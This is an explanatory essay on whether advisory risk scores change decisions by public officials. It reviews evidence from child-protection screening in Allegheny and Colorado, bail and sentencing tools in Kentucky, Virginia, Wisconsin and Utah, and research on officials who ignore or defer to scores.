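# Do advisory risk scores change what public officials decide, and what happens to people?

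## How an advisory risk score enters a decision, and how its effect is measured

Public officials often base decisions about a person on a guess about that person's future. A judge guesses whether a defendant will come back to court, and a child-protection worker guesses whether a child is in danger at home. Many agencies now also give these officials an advisory risk score, a number or category computed from records that forecasts an unwanted event. The score is advisory because the official keeps discretion, the authority to choose among the lawful decisions in a case.

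Several parts of government use advisory risk scores. In many American courts, bail judges see a forecast of whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. Judges may also see a forecast of reoffending at sentencing. Benefit agencies score claims for the chance of error or fraud, and caseworkers decide which to check. Public employment services forecast how long a newly unemployed person will stay out of work, and counsellors use the forecast when deciding how much help to offer.

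People disagree about how advisory risk scores affect officials' decisions and the people those decisions concern. Some hold that officials consider the score but decide much as they did before. Others fear that officials defer to it, and still others report that officials decide better with it. Some also object that officials can't use a score properly, or answer for using it, until the agency has stated what test a case must meet. Some of the most informative field studies come from child protection, where the best-known tool belongs to a county in Pennsylvania.

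### One report in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use, supporting professional judgement without replacing it.

Suppose a teacher calls the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County to say that two brothers, aged eight and five, keep coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff first classify the report. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it, but it can choose whether to investigate a report of neglect, such as this one (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). It either screens the report in, which sends it to investigation,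 or screens it out, which closes it. Neglect reports made up 79 per cent of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

A call screener checks the details with the teacher, adds the other people in the household, and looks them up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. Screeners could do this before 2016 too, but they had no guidance on how to weigh what they found. In conversation, they said they relied mainly on the children's ages and the allegation. They also didn't normally learn what happened to a family after their decision, so they had little chance to improve. These details come from an earlier version of the same study, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child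 Protection Systems*. It also discloses that two of its three authors built the tool under contract to the county.

An older edition of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* argues for the tool by reporting that, before its introduction, staff screened out 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. These risk levels presumably come from the model itself. If so, the figures measure how often screeners' decisions differed from the model's rankings, and they show screener error only if the model ranks families better than screeners do.

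The screener then runs the tool. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built its second version. They used reports from April 2010 to July 2014 and started with 451 variables about the child, the household, the alleged perpetrator and the report itself. A LASSO regression, which drops predictors that add little, kept 126 of them. The variables came from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. The first version had also used public-benefit records but had not considered the allegation, and the designers thought this omission might have made the score less credible to screeners.

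A model's target is the recorded event it is trained to predict. In Allegheny, the target is a court-ordered removal of the child from home within two years. The county's public page refers instead to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but removal is an act of the authorities, and much harm never leads to one. The first version also predicted whether there would be a new report about a child whose earlier report the county had screened out. The designers dropped this second target, partly because families in custody disputes attract repeated calls.

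Each child receives a score from 1 to 20, which is a rank rather than a probability. Each score covers five per cent of child-reports, so a 20 means the predicted risk is in the top five per cent. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where a score of 15 corresponded to a 14 per cent predicted chance of removal from home and a score of 20 to 48 per cent. The model therefore predicted that slightly more than half of the children with the highest score would stay at home. The Colorado screen showed the probability in one corner, but the workers seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

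Say the older brother scores 14 and the younger 9. The Allegheny screener sees one figure, the 14, because the display gives only the highest score in the household. For some other families no number appears at all. Vaithianathan and colleagues lay out the rules of the 2019 version:

| Report | What the screener sees | What follows | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child aged 16 or under | The words "High-Risk Protocol", no number | The county investigates unless a supervisor overrides and documents why | 24% |
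| Score of 10 or less, with every child aged 12 or over | The words "Low-Risk Protocol", no number | The tool recommends screening out | 4% |
| All others | The number, on a bar running from green to red | Nothing; staff have full discretion | 72% |

The county has since changed the rules. According to an April 2024 review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a family falls under the low-risk protocol if its score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The department says both protocols set the default in the software, and supervisors regularly override the defaults in an office that makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

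If the screener and supervisor send the brothers' report to investigation, an investigator from a regional office visits the home and has 60 days to finish. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so the tool can change how often courts remove children only by changing which families the county investigates.

### Prediction, recommendation and default

Those three rows of the table describe different kinds of advice, though writers on the subject often treat them as the same. With the brothers' 14, the county supplies only a prediction. A recommendation adds a proposed action, such as screening out a low-risk report, or the "release" or "detain" that a bail tool attaches to its forecast. A default is a proposed action that takes effect unless somebody intervenes. The high-risk protocol is a default, and a supervisor who departs from it has to write a justification.

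An override is a decision that departs from what the tool recommends. A score of 14 alone recommends no action, so a screener who thinks it too high and closes the case has not overridden the tool. The Associated Press, in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022), reported research from Carnegie Mellon University in which Allegheny's workers disagreed with the scores about one-third of the time. Any such count requires a line between scores that call for investigation and scores that do not, and the county has set no line for most of the reports it receives. Agreement with the protocol is easier to interpret because an automatic screen-in does recommend an action. According to the county's 2019 summary, staff concurred with 61 per cent of the automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018.

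Such a line is a threshold, the level of risk at which the decision changes. The score of 18 is a threshold for the high-risk default, but it is not a decision standard, which is the stated test a case must meet for a given decision, including what counts and how much risk is enough. Grimon and Mills describe how the Colorado agency taught its workers the difference. A child with a long history in the system will probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect under state law. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires investigation even if the family has no history and the score is low.

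The documentation rule also matters for accountability, which exists when an identifiable person or body must justify a decision with reasons others can test, with consequences if those reasons fail. Supervisors must give a written reason for departing from Allegheny's high-risk default, but not for leaving it in place.

### Two routes from a score to a changed life

The most obvious way a score can affect a decision is by changing the official's mind. The official forms a view, sees a score that points the other way, and switches. This requires several things to happen in sequence, and a worked example with invented figures shows how quickly the number of cases shrinks at each step.

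Take 1,000 cases. Officials see the score in 70 per cent of them, which is 700. In 30 per cent of those, 210 cases, the score is at odds with the official's first judgement. Officials switch in 10 per cent of the conflicts. So:

1,000 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 21 decisions changed

If one switch in ten prevents a harm, about two people are spared.

The first two percentages are close to reported figures. Workers in the Colorado trial wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they had it, and the one-third in the Associated Press report is close to the 30 per cent. The other two percentages are guesses. The rate of switching could be much higher under a strong default. Even Allegheny's 61 per cent concurrence does not measure that rate, because staff would have screened in many of those families anyway.

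At Allegheny's pace of 80 decisions a day, an effect of two people in a thousand would mean about two people spared every thirteen days, just by showing a number on a screen. A trial would almost certainly fail to detect an effect that small.

Suppose the score changes the decision in 21 of 1,000 cases. An evaluator would first compare the rate of investigation in those 1,000 cases with the rate in 1,000 cases decided without the score. If 12 of the changes are towards investigating and 9 are away from it, the rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, although 21 families received a different decision. Even if all 21 changes went in the same direction, the rate would move by only 2.1 percentage points. If about half of cases are investigated, a trial would need some 8,900 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance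 level.

Effects on harm are much harder to detect. Suppose one person in ten comes to harm without the score. We would then expect about 100 harmed people in one group and 98 in the other, but chance alone will typically make the two counts differ by about 13. Detecting the true difference would take roughly 320,000 cases in each group. The Colorado trial had 4,681 children in all. A null result from a trial of that size would be compatible with both the example above and no effect at all. Small trials can also overstate effects, because the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be those inflated by chance.

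A score can also affect a decision without anyone following it, by changing what people look at and talk about. The decision they then reach may be better or worse. Grimon and Mills think that something like this happened in Colorado, where a team of about five workers hears the full allegation, one of them reads out the score, and they talk until they agree. The score summarizes the family's past contact with the system, and the team could already look up nearly all of that information. The researchers compared the notes that teams typed during discussions with and without the score. Teams with the score appear to have paid more attention to matters that the model did not cover, such as who lives in the household and what has changed since the last report. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring families than teams without the score did.

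If the two brothers' case came before such a team, the workers would see from a score of 14 that the family has a fairly heavy record. They might then spend less time on old files and ask instead whether the hunger is new, and learn that the father lost his job last month and that a grandmother has moved in. They may then screen out a family they would otherwise have investigated, or investigate one they would otherwise have screened out. Counting how often decisions agree with the score would not show that the score had changed either decision.

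The evidence that the score works by directing attention is weaker than the evidence that access to the score made a difference. It rests on what busy people chose to type, and the trial did not vary attention separately from access. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and some agencies use scores specifically to direct attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny.

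### Why an accurate tool may change little

Developers usually report how well a tool predicts, most commonly as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Colorado tool and the second version of the Allegheny tool both reached 0.76. The designers had published a slightly higher figure for Allegheny's first version, but later called it overstated because siblings of children in the data used to build the model were also in the data used to test it.

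Adding an AUC of 0.76 to the worked example would not show whether officials look at the score, how often it contradicts them, or whether they change their decisions in response. A better model might raise the share of changed decisions that do good, but even if all 21 prevented a harm, the other 979 of the 1,000 cases would come out as before. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole, separates three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. Answering one does not answer the next; for example, a very accurate recommendation has no effect if judges routinely disregard it.

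A deeper problem is that a model forecasts how likely a bad event is, while an agency deciding whom to investigate also needs to know how much an investigation would help. The family at the highest risk may not be the one a visit would help most. Grimon and Mills suggest, as one explanation of their results, that workers may have been judging where further investigation would help, while the score measured only risk.

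An official and a score are complementary if they do better together than either does alone. A trial that gives the score to some officials and withholds it from others cannot fully test this, because it has no group in which the score decides by itself. Such a group was not legally or practically possible in Colorado, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what the algorithm would have done. Their estimate required assumptions that are not needed to compare the trial's two groups.

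Even the accuracy figure is less reliable than it looks because of a problem statisticians call selective labels: researchers see an outcome only for people who received a certain decision. In bail, the standard example, courts find out whether released defendants are arrested again, but nobody learns whether detained defendants would have been. If judges are good at spotting danger from information that isn't in the data, released defendants are safer than their files suggest, and a model trained only on them will underestimate the risk of those the judges detained.

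Allegheny's designers faced a similar problem. They had 82,211 child-reports but trained and tested the model on only the 45,801 that staff had screened in, because they could not observe whether investigating the other 36,410 would have ended in removal. As a partial remedy, they linked the reports to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh, since a child can turn up in an emergency room whether or not anyone investigated the family. They found that injury visits were more common among children with high scores. Grimon and Mills made hospital visits across Colorado the main outcome of their trial. They left out the first 30 days because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. Hospital visits are still an imperfect measure, because most have nothing to do with maltreatment.

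*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how detained defendants in bail cases would have behaved, as a group, if released. In the city studied, judges receive cases more or less at random, so they face a similar mix of defendants, yet some release far more than others. The researchers compared misconduct rates from strict judges to lenient ones and extended the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The estimate depends on the pattern continuing at release rates higher than any real judge's.

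### Ways of measuring the effect

Most of the studies that matter estimate an intention-to-treat effect, the difference made by having the score available, whether or not officials looked at it:

effect = average outcome where the score was available − average outcome where it was not

In the invented example, the intention-to-treat effect on decisions is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1 per cent. Among the 700 cases where officials saw the score, the effect is 3 per cent. An evaluator can calculate this second figure by dividing the first by 0.70, assuming that making the score available has no effect on cases where officials do not look at it. The smaller figure is usually more useful because an agency can make the score available but, while consultation is voluntary, cannot control how many of its staff read it. Comparing only the cases where officials read the score would also mix its effect with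 their reasons for consulting it.

The cleanest design randomises whether workers can see the score. In Colorado, between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer assigned each household to have its scores shown or withheld. Workers used the same interface for both groups, but it showed no score for the control group. A family that came back on a later report kept its original assignment, which matters because many families do come back. Grimon and Mills recount that in a sister trial of a similar tool elsewhere, the researchers randomised by team and day, so a returning family could be assigned differently each time and became increasingly likely to have had a score at some point. The two groups became more alike, the pandemic disrupted the work, and the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children.

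Randomisation accounts for differences between families, but not for what workers learn during the trial. In Colorado, the same workers handled both groups. If seeing scores for months changed how they read a family's history, they would also have read the histories of families with hidden scores differently, and the measured effect would be smaller than the true one. The trial also covered only one county, with its own procedures, where about 4 per cent of the children were Black. In Allegheny, more than half of reports involved a Black child.

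When a tool's recommendation changes at a certain score, researchers can compare cases on either side of that threshold. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, release rates fall sharply where the recommendation changes from release to detain. Defendants just below and just above that point should be nearly alike, so little besides the recommendation could explain the drop. The comparison assumes that nobody adjusts scores to move cases across the threshold and that nothing else changes there. The second assumption would fail in Allegheny, where at 18 the default appears, the wording changes to "high risk," and the number is no longer shown. Comparing 17s with 18s would measure the combined effect of all three changes. The method also measures only how a recommendation affects cases near the threshold, not what the score did for a family at 5. If the mere presence of a score shifts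 attention equally on both sides, the comparison will show no effect from this.

Often there is no lottery or usable cutoff, only the date the tool was introduced. A simple before-and-after comparison is then almost useless for measuring the tool's effect, because agencies rarely change one thing at a time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that after the second version of the tool was introduced, the chance that an investigated neglect report led to services fell by 8 percentage points. But the chance also fell for abuse reports, which the tool could not affect because the county must investigate them, so something else was changing in those months.

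Researchers can correct for this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the group that the tool reached. If acceptance after abuse reports had fallen by a hypothetical 5 points, the estimated effect of the tool would be the remaining 3 points. This estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the tool.

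A suitable control group may not exist. The county's abuse reports cannot serve as one for the screening decision, because staff screened in all of them both before and after the tool was introduced, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared neglect reports involving Black children with those involving White children, before and after August 2016. Since the tool was used for both groups, this design can show whether the gap between them narrowed, but not whether the tool made investigation more or less likely overall.

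Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county that had a control group by accident, because its case-management software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions changed in the two sessions after the county introduced the tool, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Unlike in Allegheny, they had a group of comparable reports that staff in the same office screened without the score over the same months. Their estimate would be wrong if supervisors began steering particular kinds of report towards the morning. It would also be too small if workers who sat in both sessions carried habits from one into the other, a weakness the Colorado trial shares.

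## The view that officials absorb the score and decide as before

Some researchers doubt that advisory risk scores change much about how officials decide cases. On this view, officials skip the score or glance at it and fit it into habits they formed long ago, and they reach mostly the same decisions as before.

### Why discretion might blunt advice

This argument predates risk software. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges, who have too many cases for the time they have and work under rules too general to settle individual cases. Their managers can't watch most of what they do. These officials cope by rationing their attention, sorting people into familiar types and adapting rules to fit the day's work. Lipsky argued that these routines together amount to the policy the public actually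 gets.

Judges adapt a law that tells them to consult a score, as they adapt other rules. A judge with a crowded bail list and a quick way of reading files would need a reason to change that method, and reading a score takes time even when it adds nothing. Such quick methods seem to be common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in their review of judicial risk tools, describe a 1975 study of judges who claimed to weigh the charges, criminal record, employment and local ties when setting bail, but who appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

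Time pressure could also have the opposite effect, because an overworked official might welcome a number that settles the case. So we can't tell from Lipsky's account alone whether officials will ignore a score or rely on it. The view that they absorb it also depends on the claim that professionals protect their own judgement. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin make that claim in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), based on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a mid-sized criminal court. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises Brayne and Christin's findings as showing that professionals substantially resisted algorithmic tools. Where staff did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation.

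*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) draws one motive from the same two researchers' fieldwork, in which police officers and legal professionals feared that managers could use the tools to monitor them and narrow their discretion.

If discretion moves in this way, a study that looks only at judges may miss it. A judge could follow every recommendation while the person who fills in the risk form decides what the recommendation will be.

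### Kentucky's law and its fading effect

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. The same law made release without posting money the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could decide otherwise if they gave a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson, uses records of more than a million criminal cases to trace what followed.

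In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and the rise was larger among those with low or moderate scores, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The share of defendants who actually got out of jail before trial rose much less than 13 points. Part of the reason is presumably that many defendants can pay the bail a judge sets. Dropping the bail requirement saves them money but doesn't change whether they go home. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased with the additional releases.

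Rural judges changed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere in Kentucky, so the same statute and tool had different effects depending on the judge, as we would expect from Lipsky's account. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Without that adjustment, the law could seem to favour white defendants, because rural Kentucky is mostly white.

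The evidence from Kentucky only partly supports the view that officials absorb a score and decide as before. The law introduced a score and a default together, so nobody can attribute the first 13 points to the information in the score alone. Alex Albright's study of the same reform, for instance, is about how judges treated the recommendation. The later decline is better evidence, since judges drifted back toward their earlier practice while the statute was still in force. But the decline took more than four years, and other things could have changed in that time. If a little more than half of the 13 points had gone by 2016, some six points remained, which would be a large lasting effect for an advisory score.

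### Virginia's sentences changed but its results did not

In 2003, Virginia began giving judges a risk assessment for felony sentencing, mainly to keep people at low risk of reoffending out of prison. It came with a recommendation to divert them to another punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response. In the 2019 version, they report that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. Yet they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

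Risk assessment changed how Virginia judges sentenced defendants, although people sometimes cite the state as a case in which it had no effect. The score mattered a great deal for defendants who received longer or shorter sentences because of it, even though these changes can cancel out in an average.

Better information about risk did not reduce reoffending, in large part because of how judges treated the young. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so a tool that considers age gives them higher scores. But many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and so set aside some of the tool's most useful information about risk. These departures followed a pattern, which suggests that the judges had aims other than preventing crime, and Stevenson and Doleac do not treat them as mere mistakes. Dyevre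 and Shahvaroughi report that marital status, employment and race also predicted departures from the advice.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. According to Pruss, young defendants would have served longer. To address the selective-labels problem, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the simulation may understate the rise in reoffending.

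As in Kentucky, the tool's influence shrank over time, and judges used the scores less. They may have tried the scores and found them unhelpful, or they may have gone back to old habits once the novelty passed.

Virginia's judges also varied widely in their use of risk assessment, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan report in *Judging Risk*, even though people had hailed the state's instrument as a national model. Their survey found that judges' attitudes were just as divided. A statewide average therefore combines judges who relied on the score with judges who ignored it, so a small average effect does not mean that every judge responded little. In a 2018 policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

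### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Kentucky and Virginia each introduced a tool statewide, which left no control group. Two court trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool used in dozens of American jurisdictions, did have control groups. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. A local set of rules then converts these into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring.

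In the first trial, researchers assigned cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered each case in order of arrival (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The number determined whether the judge received the PSA, which made the assignment essentially random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the defence lawyer also described how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had work or family there. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

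The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), treated the decision as a choice between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go without a deposit. A judge can err by demanding cash from somebody who would not have been arrested again, or by giving a signature bond to somebody who would. Neither error was significantly more or less common when the judge had the PSA. Judges who received it followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but that figure, like Allegheny's concurrence figure, includes decisions they would have made anyway.

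Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this trial reasonably powered. It had 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30 per cent of them. If the cases are split evenly, a trial of that size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but the trial would probably have missed a difference of two or three points.

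A trial in one bail court also measures only how the judge or judges there respond to a score. The differences among Virginia's judges show that one judge cannot represent them all. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to examine this problem. The paper describes simulations that replace the real decisions with those of invented judges who respond more or less readily to the PSA, to see how much the estimated average effect changes. Adding more defendants to a trial does not solve the problem, because it does not add variety among the judges.

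The second trial, in four Utah counties, is much larger. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests. In Utah, a judge makes the first bail decision alone at a computer, with no hearing. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge looks up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA. The researchers use the trial mainly to illustrate a statistical method, but a table in their paper counts how often judges released people without cash bail. Adding up its cells gives these rates:

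| Cases | Released without cash bail, judge not shown the PSA | Released without cash bail, judge shown the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 24% |
| PSA recommended such release | 20% | 28% |
| PSA did not recommend it | 15% | 16% |

With roughly 5,000 cases in each group, the overall difference of more than five points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it comes from cases in which the PSA recommended release. We would expect this pattern if judges read the recommendation and some acted on it.

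These figures are unadjusted, and "release" here means only that the judge did not require cash bail. A person might still stay in jail on other charges. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that judges decide as they did before. Judges also often resisted the recommendations, declining to release somebody without cash bail in 72 per cent of the cases where they saw a recommendation to do so.

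By the paper's figures, about 16 per cent of people across all cases were rearrested within two years without the PSA and 17 per cent with it, a difference well within the range of chance. So with the PSA, judges in Utah asked fewer people for cash bail, and rearrests did not clearly rise or fall. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much one values sparing a person from cash bail, since the trial had a null result if judged only by the tool's effect on crime.

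The trials don't show why the PSA appeared to do more in Utah than in Dane County, and the two true effects may not differ much. A trial the size of Dane County's would miss an effect as large as Utah's about three times in ten. But there are two plausible explanations for a difference. Utah's judges were far stricter than the tool, so they had more room to move towards it. They also relied on files that contained little information, without a defence lawyer to tell them about the person's job and family, and a score may count for more when an official has little other information.

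### Other evidence and the 2026 review

A trial in university admissions, where officials have richer files, fits the last explanation. At a selective American university, Lee and colleagues randomised which of two scores admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants. The scores came from two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Officers also had the applicants' essays, recommendation letters and academic records. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed widely.

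This is good evidence that the particular score an official sees can matter very little. We can't tell from it whether having a score at all changed anything, because officers saw one for every applicant. The university also presented the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved earlier attention, with no threshold or recommended decision. Utah's judges received a specific recommendation, and they seem to have responded to it.

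Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the court evidence and conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. They rely heavily on the Dane County trial and on frequent overrides elsewhere, including in the bail courts that Angelova and colleagues studied. Laboratory results are similar. In one experiment, participants changed their prediction in 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

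Some of the evidence in the review points to larger effects than its conclusion does. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio implies 39 per cent, a fall of 11 points. More than half of the studies carried a serious risk of bias, which is a reason to discount this figure. The review's conclusion therefore reflects a lack of good evidence for large effects as much as good evidence that the effects are small. The review also selected studies through targeted searches, mostly from 2010 to 2025, and describes Dane County as the only randomised field trial to date. The Utah figures would make its conclusion about decisions harder to defend, but not its conclusion about crime.

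The reviewers also think the evidence should reduce concern about automation bias, which is following a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. They point out that judges often override recommendations and that the influence of Virginia's tool fell over time. Those facts count against wholesale deference. But a judge who rejects half of all recommendations may still accept some of the others too readily, and an average can't show which ones.

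### How officials keep a score from mattering

Interviews help explain why judges and court staff disregard scores. Pruss spoke with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania, where courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument early in the pandemic. The tool estimates the chance that a person will be convicted again within three years of release. Legislators wanted it to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

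Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Many found it unhelpful, with good reason given its design. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the display of risk scores. The final version only encouraged judges to order "additional information" about people at low or high risk, usually a report by a probation officer. The tool could change a sentence only if it led a judge to order a report and something in the report changed the judge's mind.

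In practice, the process stopped at the first step. In many counties, the reports contained what judges could learn by talking to the defendant. In others, they already included a different risk assessment. A report could also take 60 days, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks on a computer program's suggestion. Some judges didn't know where to find the recommendation, and one was attending a training session by video during the interview.

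Many of the judges also worried about racial bias or disliked the idea of a formula, but Pruss thinks these were secondary reasons. Most wanted more data at sentencing, and over half would have liked more meaningful information, such as which programmes work best in cases involving drug use. Pruss therefore attributes the resistance to how the state built and introduced the tool, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms. The commission's own early analysis also found the tool had no impact.

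Pruss opposes these tools and regards the case as support for abolishing them, but a narrower conclusion seems safer. The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored didn't show them a score, and using it meant waiting for a report they didn't want. Their indifference to it is weak evidence of how they would treat a score that gave them new information.

Officials can also resist a risk score before a judge sees it. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work for *Overriding (In)justice*, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of them worked for pretrial agencies, whose officers prepare risk assessments for bail hearings. Virginia's bail tool is separate from its sentencing tool. An officer interviews the defendant in jail and enters facts such as employment and drug history. The tool adds up points to assign a risk level, and a grid combines that level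 with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

The facts leave room for judgement. One officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, including at informal jobs. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state manual counts past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but does not say how far back an officer should look. Two officers could therefore interview the same person, each believe they had followed the rules, and send the judge different recommendations.

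Some officers deliberately change the answers used to calculate the score. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would change the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the change if it seemed legitimate. Research that compares defendants just above and just below a threshold is reliable only if nobody does this. Such changes can also make judges seem to follow recommendations more than they do, since an officer who knows the local judge may bring the recommendation closer to what that judge would have decided anyway.

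Officers can also override the recommendation openly by writing a short justification for the court. State guidelines limit overrides to 15 per cent of recommendations, but officers can get around the limit by adding comments about "mitigating" or "aggravating" circumstances without recording an override. A formal override leaves a reason that the judge can read and a supervisor can count, but an officer who defines employment generously leaves no such record. The cap therefore restricts only the most visible use of discretion, much as Brayne and Christin's account would predict.

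Officers gave Riley several reasons for departing from the tool. One opposed releasing homeless heroin users because they might overdose, whereas the tool counts only rearrest and missed court dates as risks. Another wanted extra conditions for a person whose first charge was arson, because the lack of a record gave the officer little to go on. Others feared blame. Defendants charged with sexual offences against children often have no criminal record, so the tool may recommend release, and one officer refused to pass on that recommendation because of how it would look. Another recommended no bond in rape cases so that the judge would have to decide whether to release the person. If the person then committed another rape, nobody could say that the pretrial office had supported the release.

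Fear of blame pushes officers towards recommending detention, but their other motives can favour either detention or release. If a defendant is addicted to drugs, one officer may recommend jail for the defendant's safety and another may recommend release with counselling.

Riley's interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are. Officers from 22 of Virginia's 35 pretrial agencies took part, and any who had stretched the rules may have been reluctant to admit it. Some officers used no overrides, and one firmly believed the tool gives the best results when staff apply it exactly as written.

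Kentucky has tried to remove much of this discretion by using the PSA, which requires no interview, and having staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores. But the state's Supreme Court also directs pretrial officers to report on a defendant's finances, past conduct and history of drug or alcohol use. An officer can still make release or detention seem more sensible by choosing which details to emphasise. Riley warns that tighter control would require closer surveillance of staff and could suppress their judgement in unusual cases, where the tool's data include few similar people.

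## The view that officials defer to the score

Other critics worry that officials will rely too heavily on scores. A caseworker who accepts whatever the software produces is still in charge of the case but no longer catches the tool's mistakes. Utah's judges released more people when they saw the recommendation, so advice can evidently change officials' decisions. It is harder to establish whether it does so when officials have good reason to reject it.

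### Two biases and four causes

Writers on deference are mostly concerned with automation bias. A benefits officer would show this bias if he treated a claim as fraudulent because the software had flagged a missing payslip, even though the payslip was in the file. Psychologists have documented automation bias in aviation and health care, where people have long worked with automated aids. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of the bias.

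Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. An officer might accept a high fraud score for an immigrant but double-check the same score for someone born in the country. This officer rejects plenty of advice, so would look independent in a count of overrides. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *‘Just like I thought’* that police officers tended to follow a computer's recommendations when these matched their own intuitive judgement. Advice used this way would change few decisions, though it might make officials more confident in those they would have made anyway.

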